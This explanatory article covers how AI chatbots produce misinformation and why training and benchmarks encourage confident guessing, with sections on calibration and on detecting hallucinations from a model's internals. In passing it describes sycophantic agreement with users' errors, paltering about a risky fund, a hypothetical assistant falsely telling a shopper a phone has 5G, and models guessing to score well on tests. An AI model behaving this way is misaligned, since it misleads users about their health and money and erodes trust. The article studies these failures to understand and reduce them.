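# Misinformation from AI systems that do not track human welfare: how it arises and what harm it does

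## What counts as AI misinformation, and what counts as benefit?

AI misinformation is false or misleading information that an AI system produces, usually in reply to an ordinary question. The best-known sources are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer fluently on almost any subject, from tax deadlines to chest pain. Typically, the user wants to know something and the company meant its product to help, but the answer is wrong, or is accurate and still leaves the user with a false idea.

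The audience for such answers is very large. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, and over 100 million people paid for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had already claimed 1.2 billion by its own count at the end of September, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

### From text prediction to chatbot

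The core of a chatbot is a language model, a program trained on text to predict the next piece of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives passages from a large body of writing and assigns a probability to each possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next becomes a little more probable. After enough repetitions, the model has learned grammar, style and many facts, because all of them help it predict the next word. But the passages are not labeled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so pretraining treats an inaccurate obituary the same way as an accurate one.

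A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a request for a soup recipe, it may well produce five more requests for recipes. Post-training is all the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. Developers supply worked examples of good answers, set problems with checkable solutions, and reward answers that people like. They increasingly look to this stage for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

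Rewarding what people like usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters read two or more answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those marks, so it can score millions of answers that no human will read. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. The raters may care a lot about accuracy, but the procedure records only which answer they chose, and a rater who cannot tell that a confident answer is wrong will sometimes choose it.

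Many chatbots also fetch web pages or documents while they answer, which engineers call retrieval. The software adds the text it finds to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both. Retrieval gives the model more recent facts than its training did, along with any errors in the pages. People now use these chatbots much as they use a search engine. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five at Google, including queries about health and finance. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, and the analytics firm Ahrefs estimated about 12 percent using data from mid-2025.

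### Four ways to leave someone with a false belief

An invented fact is one that no source supplied. OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the team. It confidently gave three different titles, all wrong, and then three wrong dates for his birthday. The differing titles suggest that the model was not copying from a source. It generated text that resembled an answer, for statistical reasons that go back to pretraining. A plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence is usually called a hallucination. Some writers use the word much more broadly, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) includes excessive praise and a false impression of consensus. The narrow sense is more useful because the broad one groups together faults with quite different causes.

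Other errors are copied from sources that are wrong. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on the risks of chatbots for individual users, notes that the text developers collect from the internet contains misinformation. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. People repeated that myth long before chatbots existed, so a model that repeats it most likely learned it from human writing. A copied error may also have once been sound advice. American guidance on breast cancer screening settled on a starting age of 40 after decades of debate over whether to begin at 50, and arguments for 50 remain on many older pages.

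A chatbot can misinform users by agreeing with their mistakes, as when someone says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the chatbot confirms it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), which gives this example, calls it informational sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear instead of what is accurate. It doesn't necessarily come from a lack of knowledge, since a model that agrees about Sydney may well answer "Canberra" to a neutral question. The paper also describes a cognitive form, in which a student writes that one failed exam has ruined their whole future and the chatbot replies that they are probably right. This form is harder to catch because the claim can't be checked in a reference book.

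A true statement can also mislead. Suppose a customer asks about an investment fund, and the assistant correctly replies that the fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out the high risks. A fact-checker would find no false sentence in that answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this way of misleading people paltering.

These categories describe how an answer came about, which often can't be determined from the answer alone. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible origins for the sentence "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety". The model may lack the facts and fill in something plausible. It may have the facts, which are mixed or negative, but agree with the user because RLHF rewarded agreement. Or it may be pursuing an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that is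 easier to achieve if the user is hopeful. Claiming the third requires evidence that the model chose the falsehood because it would mislead, and Shi and colleagues think most current sycophancy is more plausibly a by-product of training. *HACK* (2025) adopts a related distinction from Evans and colleagues (2021) between answers that are factually wrong and answers that depart from the model's own internal "beliefs". The invented birthday is factually wrong but may not depart from the model's "beliefs", while agreement about Sydney can be factually wrong and also depart from them.

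Researchers have studied the four unevenly. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. All 50 test for fabricated content, but only nine test for the omission of relevant facts, and three touch on true statements that mislead. A falling error rate on these tests therefore suggests that models are inventing fewer facts, but it is weak evidence about cases like the investment fund.

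All four differ from disinformation, which is false information that people spread in order to deceive. A restaurant owner who has a chatbot write fake reviews accusing a rival of food poisoning is spreading disinformation. Misinformation is a wider term for false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Usage varies a lot (one review of health research counted 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms), but the reasoning in the National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) carries over well to chatbots. The American committee behind it left intent out of its definition because intent belongs to whoever creates or shares a claim, not to the claim itself, and is very hard to establish. Intent is even harder to establish for a language model, because people disagree about whether it has intentions at all, but they can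 check whether its answer fits the evidence. The committee also counted claims that a text merely implies, so a true statement can be misinformation if it implies something false.

### Approval, preference, engagement and welfare

An answer can also be good or bad for the person who asked. This effect is much harder to measure than accuracy, so companies and researchers tend to measure a proxy for it.

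Approval is how well a person rates an answer at the time, before its consequences are known. A thumbs-up under a reply records approval. Preference is which of several answers a person would choose, and RLHF raters supply it. Engagement is how much people use a product. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, and four times the total time spent. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, including the later results of acting on an answer. Philosophers dispute what a good life consists of, but on most accounts losing one's savings or health makes a life worse.

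A shopping scenario of the kind that Liang and colleagues use in their experiments shows how far approval, preference and engagement can diverge from welfare. A shopper who wants a cheap phone with 5G asks an AI assistant for help. The shopper can see only the prices, while the assistant can also see the features, and the cheapest phone has no 5G. The researchers deliberately chose the cheapest item because the shopper would be most pleased to get the feature at the lowest price, so an honest answer has to disappoint. Suppose the assistant says the phone has 5G. The shopper is delighted and gives five stars before discovering the mistake, so approval is high. Shown both answers side by side with no way to check either, the shopper would probably prefer the false one. Engagement may also rise when the shopper returns to buy a case, and again when they return to sort out the mistake. Only welfare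 falls, because the shopper has paid for a phone without the feature they wanted.

The four mostly agree. For example, clear and correct instructions for unblocking a sink please people and also unblock the sink. The four disagree when the user cannot judge the answer when rating it, which is the case for a large share of the questions people most need help with, including medical and legal ones.

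The gap between what a model says and what is true is separate from the gap between what developers reward a model for and what benefits people. The 5G answer shows both gaps, but a model could be accurate in every sentence and still sell the risky fund if training had rewarded the sale. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for Bengio's review, states that hallucinations "have become less common". Fewer hallucinations narrow the gap between output and truth, but they don't necessarily bring the rewards closer to people's interests.

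### From a false answer to harm

Falsehood and harm are also separate. Someone who learns from a chatbot that astronauts can see the Great Wall is misinformed but probably unharmed. A false answer does harm only if someone believes it, acts on it, and gets a bad result. In the supplement example, a reader who doubts the claim about clinical evidence is safe, and so is one who believes it but never buys the bottle. A reader who takes the supplement alongside effective treatment loses a little money. A reader who gives up the treatment and gets worse is seriously harmed. The person harmed may not be the one who believed the claim, as when an employer reads an invented accusation about a job applicant.

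The National Academies' committee would disagree with part of this, since it presumed that all misinformation is at least minimally harmful because false beliefs undermine a person's ability to decide for themselves. That reasoning has some merit, but it makes misinformation harmful by definition and doesn't help distinguish a false belief about the Great Wall from one that leads someone to abandon treatment. The committee treated how much harm misinformation does as an open question.

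True statements can do harm too, and the best measurement of this comes from human journalism. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study by Jennifer Allen and two co-authors. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and measured the effect on each person's intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links popular on Facebook during the first three months of the American vaccine rollout, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view but drew only 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views. A single headline from a respected newspaper, about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, drew 54.9 million views, although the article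 itself acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain.

CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that the unflagged sceptical stories together lowered the intention to vaccinate by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, about 46 times the 0.05-point drop from the flagged ones. These figures are projections from a survey, and they measure what people intended to do rather than what they did. A chatbot's answer also differs from a headline because it goes to one person who asked for it. But Allen's main point, that potential harm depends on both persuasion and exposure, applies whether a person or an AI wrote the words.

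The number of people harmed by false or misleading chatbot answers is the number who receive one, times the share who believe it, times the share of those who act on it, times the share for whom the action turns out badly. Each share may be small, but with 1.2 billion weekly users, a combined rate of one in a million (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic) would still mean 1,200 people harmed every week. Researchers rarely observe all of these steps. An audit, in which they put fixed questions to a working system and grade the answers, measures only how often false answers appear. Lawsuits and medical case reports start with a person who has already come to harm, and someone then has to work out how much of that harm the answer caused.

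## Why does training produce confident falsehoods?

A language model can pick up falsehoods from its training text, but it would probably invent some even if every sentence in that text were true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute this to pretraining, which pushes a model toward making up details about things that follow no pattern, and to the tests developers use afterwards, which reward guessing. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and revises a September 2025 preprint by OpenAI researchers and a colleague at Georgia Tech.

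### From writing text to judging it

The proof links generation, in which a model writes a text, to classification, in which it decides whether a given text is valid. Classification is in a sense easier, because a model that writes only valid texts must in effect have ruled out the invalid ones. Statisticians have studied classification for decades and know a lot about why classifiers fail. If a model that classifies badly must also write badly, that knowledge applies to hallucination too.

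To make the comparison exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all the plausible texts a model might produce into a valid set, V, and a set of errors, E. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood, while "I don't know" belongs to V. They assume that the training text is a sample from a wider body of writing that contains no errors. Then, purely as a step in the proof, they imagine a test in which half the items come from that wider body and the other half are picked at random from E. The model is taken to classify an item as valid if it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

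Theorem 1 gives a minimum error rate for any pretrained model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the threshold rule classifies wrongly. |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ (delta), is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of error-free writing that does.

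A single birthday shows how the terms fit together. Suppose Maria's date of birth appears in the wider body of writing but not in the sample the model learned from, so the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the rule rejects them all. This is correct for the wrong dates, which make up half the test, and incorrect for the true date, which makes up the other half. The misclassification rate is therefore 1/2, and δ is zero because no date is above the threshold. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7 percent.

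The factor of two comes from the two ways to fail the test. One is to accept an error. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The other is to reject a valid text. If a large share of the error-free writing falls below the threshold, a similar share of the model's output does too, within δ. Each valid text in that output has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts contribute only a little, at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest must be errors.

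The result is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the real text. If too much of the model's output lay above the threshold, scaling all those probabilities down slightly would reduce the loss, so training should already have made that change. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. It is weak because a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero despite having learned nothing. The OpenAI preprint reprints measurements of GPT-4 that fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated, but less so after reinforcement learning.

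### Facts that appear only once

A model trained on enough text can spell words correctly in sentences it has never seen because spelling follows rules, but no rule would let it work out someone's birthday. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting pet photos by the pet's birthday, which no algorithm could learn to do, however advanced.

For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthdays. The names of capital cities appear many times, so their share is close to zero and the theorem gives no useful minimum for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

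The minimum depends on facts in the training data because they can be used to estimate how many facts are missing from it, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a survey belong to species recorded only once, about a fifth of further sightings will probably be of species not yet recorded. In the same way, a model may have memorized every obituary that appears only once in its training data and still get a similar proportion of questions about people whose obituaries weren't included.

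The full formula subtracts δ and two other terms: 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates, these two terms add up to about one percentage point, so the 20 percent becomes 19. With only a million examples, the last term alone is almost 12 points, which makes the result much less informative.

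The theorem still applies when the training text has been cleaned of errors and plenty of "I don't know" has been added. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that memorizes every fact it sees. On all other questions, it abstains as often as the error-free text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. This model is perfectly calibrated, yet its error rate is about the share of facts that appear once, so no one could prove a much higher minimum error rate under the same assumptions. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments on real models by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely corroborate the predicted relationship.

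### Errors that missing facts do not explain

Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which this theory doesn't fully explain. Publications turn up on personal web pages, CVs and reference lists, so few should appear only once. The invented references don't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but something else must explain the excess. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

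Other errors arise because a model represents text in a way that doesn't suit the task. The OpenAI preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Models receive text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, listed the letters one at a time and correctly counted one D.

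A model can also have the right fact and fail to use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, if the choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" must be Fermi. But training text links relativity to Einstein so often that a model may answer "Einstein" anyway. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, all without web access. Many errors remained even where the model got the deciding facts right when asked about them separately.

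Hu and colleagues found similar failures in everyday choices. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too. On 500 questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6 percent for Gemini to 36.4 percent for DeepSeek. The researchers designed the questions as traps, so these rates don't indicate how often ordinary users get wrong answers, but the errors suggest that a model with no gaps in its knowledge would still hallucinate. The researchers attribute the errors to associations that are very common in pretraining text. Their mathematical version of this explanation is less certain than the test results, because it assumes that the wording of the question doesn't change which candidate answer the model favors.

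Models also copy falsehoods from human writing, like the myth about the Great Wall. The classic demonstration is TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans with 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The best model was truthful on 58 percent of them, compared with 94 percent for humans. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which may be because they imitate human writing better, including its mistakes. These results are now mainly of historical interest because, according to the OpenAI preprint, post-training has made models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories less often.

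A statement can also be true when a model learns it and false by the time someone asks. Pretraining ends on a particular date, and the model doesn't change by itself when a government falls or a company withdraws a drug. For example, a long-serving prime minister's name could appear many thousands of times in the training text, so the model would still give it with high confidence after the prime minister had left office. The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that the right answers are the same in training and in use. Retrieval helps only if the model relies on a newer page over what it learned earlier.

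### Why guessing pays

Post-training reduces these errors and could remove many of them by teaching models to abstain when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a falsehood. However unsure a model is, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point.

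Developers compare versions of a model by their scores and keep the data, designs and training methods that raise those scores. If two versions have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that admits uncertainty. Scoring can therefore favor guessing even if models don't pursue high scores.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An invented answer may therefore score higher than "I don't know" even on WildBench.

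Accuracy scores don't show how often a model gives a false answer instead of abstaining. OpenAI compared two of its own small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52 percent of questions, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1 percent, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. The older model scored two points higher on accuracy but gave almost three times as many false answers. When the newer model answered, it was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for o4-mini.

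For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison, in which GPT-5-mini got 20.8 percent wrong and o4-mini 76.8 percent. They then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 percent, but its error rate rose to 76.7 percent. About nine in ten of its additional answers were wrong. It had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, which suggests that it has some internal sign of its own uncertainty.

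### Making errors cost something

One remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If a model's answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, guessing has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the model should answer. In general, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty. That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 75 percent for a penalty of 3 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. With no penalty it is zero, so scoring on accuracy alone rewards guessing however small the chance of being right.

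Penalizing wrong answers without stating the penalty creates a different problem. A model that answers only when it is at least 75 percent confident will abstain too often on a test that deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, and answer too often on one that deducts 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a question might end with the instruction that correct answers receive 1 point and incorrect ones −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 percent likely to be right. They want developers to add such rules to the main benchmarks because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

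They tried the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered both unaided and with a simple safeguard, in which it produced two answers independently and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. The researchers used default settings and didn't adjust for cost, so the results are a poor guide to which company's model is best. The table gives average points per question, first unaided and then with the safeguard.

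| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

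The safeguard lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, but it also prevented many falsehoods. GPT-5's errors fell from about 44 percent of questions to 14 percent, while its accuracy fell by only seven points. A developer who cared about an accuracy leaderboard would still have had a reason to reject the safeguard. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The improvement at zero is weaker evidence because the researchers changed the safeguard there, having the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

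The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, which is worse than they would have done by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

The experiment shows that a stated rule changes which methods look worthwhile, but it involved no retraining, so it leaves open whether new leaderboards would produce more reliable chatbots. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation. Human raters also influence post-training, and they may reward confident falsehoods just as benchmarks do.

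### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers have concluded that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala made an earlier version of the argument about one-off facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Xu and colleagues (2024) argued from the theory of computation that no model can learn every function a computer can compute, so a model used as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong.

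The OpenAI preprint argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. A system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers would be easy to build, and it would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Theorem 1 allows for such systems because of δ. A model that abstains on every question puts all its output above the threshold, while little of the error-free writing is above it, so δ is close to 1 and the minimum error rate falls to zero. A model can therefore avoid hallucinating by giving up the calibration that pretraining encourages.

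Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework treats as true only what the source of the training documents can produce. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The framework also leaves out questions, so it can't represent a model declining to answer a user's question. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output as a hallucination, which includes answering "I don't know", while the narrower definition counts only confident falsehoods.

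The reply refutes the claim that it is mathematically inevitable for every chatbot to state falsehoods. In a talk about the OpenAI paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. But a chatbot that declines most questions isn't much use. The preprint cites work on this trade-off by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who showed that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Developers can reduce falsehoods by accepting fewer answers. How many useful answers they lose depends on how well a model's confidence separates the questions it would get right from the ones it would get wrong.

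### The theory's assumptions and OpenAI's interest

The theorems apply to much simpler conditions than those in which people use chatbots. They assume that the training text has no errors and that users ask the same kinds of questions that appear in training. The result about one-off facts also assumes that each fact is independent of the others and that there is only one way to write it. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail, which is plausible, but they don't prove how much higher. Theorem 1 is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions with one right and one wrong answer, because |V|/|E| is then 1, which cancels out the rest of the bound. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

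More importantly, the minimum rates apply to pretrained models, which few people use directly. Nobody can calculate how often ChatGPT will get a birthday wrong from the share of birthdays that appear only once in the training data. The paper argues that hallucinations survive post-training because of incentives, but it doesn't measure how many would disappear if the benchmarks changed.

Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also doesn't account for how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. A penalty of 3 for both would be better than no penalty, but it wouldn't reflect how much each error harms the person who relies on it.

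Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, according to the competing-interests statement published with Kalai and colleagues' paper. The fourth, Vempala of Georgia Tech, declared no competing interests. These ties matter little for the theorems and experiments, since anyone can check the proofs and the code is public, but they matter more for the paper's emphasis on leaderboards. That emphasis spreads responsibility for hallucination across the whole field, even though companies choose which scores to advertise. OpenAI has published its models' results on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. A company can report scores that penalize errors without waiting for the leaderboards to change. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, uses a net score that subtracts a point for every wrong answer.

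## Can a model tell when it does not know?

GPT-5-mini's pattern of abstaining hints that the model has an internal signal of uncertainty. Researchers have looked for such signals in the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, in its internal activity, and in what it writes when asked how sure it is, but these three measures often give conflicting results.

### Calibration, and how post-training weakens it

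Suppose a chatbot answers 200 trivia questions. It is 70 percent confident in half of its answers and gets 70 of those 100 right. It is 90 percent confident in the rest and gets 90 right. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy at both levels. If it had got only 60 right at 90 percent confidence, it would have been overconfident by 30 points on half the questions, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would have averaged 15 points across all 200. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

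A chatbot can be well calibrated and still give no useful warning. If it gave 200 answers, each with 80 percent confidence, and got 160 right, its calibration would be perfect, but its confidence would not show which 40 were wrong. Researchers use a score called AUROC to measure how well a signal such as confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

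A chatbot's confidence in an answer is hard to define because the chatbot can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70 percent confident in Paris. By this measure, nearly all the pretrained models they tested, even very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

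Their explanation, like the argument for a small δ, is that pretraining corrects overconfidence because doing so reduces the loss. This correction works only if the model can predict its own likely answer before it starts writing. On math problems, pretrained models lost their calibration when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

Training on preferences or rewards provides no such correction. If one answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, a model that maximizes its reward should give that answer every time, which makes it look certain. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model. The pretrained version and one further trained on worked examples were fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained on preferences between answers was not.

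*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects to compare six openly available models before and after post-training. Average accuracy rose from 68 to 73 percent, but average calibration error also rose, from 6 to 22 points. Most of that increase came from the training itself and a small part from the chat format.

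Engineers worry most about the errors a model makes with near certainty, because a filter that looks for low confidence will miss them. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of small models on about 22,000 factual questions. The pretrained versions gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95 percent confidence, and the post-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061. The post-trained models made only 15 to 24 percent more errors overall, which can't account for a rise of 10 to 35 times in confident errors. Part of the rise may reflect more uniform wording, since Huang and colleagues calculated confidence from the probability of each word rather than from the meaning of the answer.

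Developers could probably undo some of this damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on worked examples restored calibration in a small Qwen model that had lost it during reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers rarely try because standard evaluations don't measure calibration, just as they give no credit for abstaining.

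### How a familiar name produces an invention

While a model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these lists into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognizable subject, such as sport or a city. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress a feature and see how the answer changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool on Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active on known names, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on unknown ones, such as the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine". When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller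 model declined almost every question, even one about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented details about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The features came from the pretrained model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) later traced more of the process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the model was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing in the name suppressed these features, so it replied that it had no record of him. The name Michael Jordan activated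 features for familiar people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, fell between the two. Asked to name one of his papers, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers' account of the error runs as follows:

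1. The question activated the "can't answer" features, as any question would.
2. Karpathy's name activated some of the same familiarity features as Jordan's, though more weakly.
3. Those features suppressed the "can't answer" features, although the model had no reliable title to give.
4. Having begun an answer, the model needed a title. Its associations between Karpathy and deep learning made a famous deep-learning paper a plausible choice.

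When the researchers strongly suppressed the familiarity features, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team whose name was less familiar. The error about Karpathy therefore arose because the model's decision to answer depended on how familiar his name was rather than on whether it could recall the requested fact.

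This account is incomplete, because Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to alter the answers, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. But a study of quite different models supports the distinction between recognizing a name and having the facts. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, on famous, obscure and invented names. Measures of how widely the model's activity was spread, taken before it wrote a word, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 at every size. Yet out of 42 famous athletes, the smallest model described none correctly in all five attempts, and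 the largest did so for only 19. Some answers failed because a length limit cut them off, but many identified the athlete correctly and added invented achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

### Probes for false statements

Recognizing a name is only part of the problem, so other researchers train probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether what it is writing is false. A linear probe multiplies each number in a layer by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes almost no compute.

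In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They had models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine and law. Claude then searched the web and labeled each name, date or citation as supported or not, and the researchers trained the probes to predict those labels from the model's internal activity. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly adjusted the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which takes more computation because it measures how much the meaning varies across several answers to the same question, reached 0.71.

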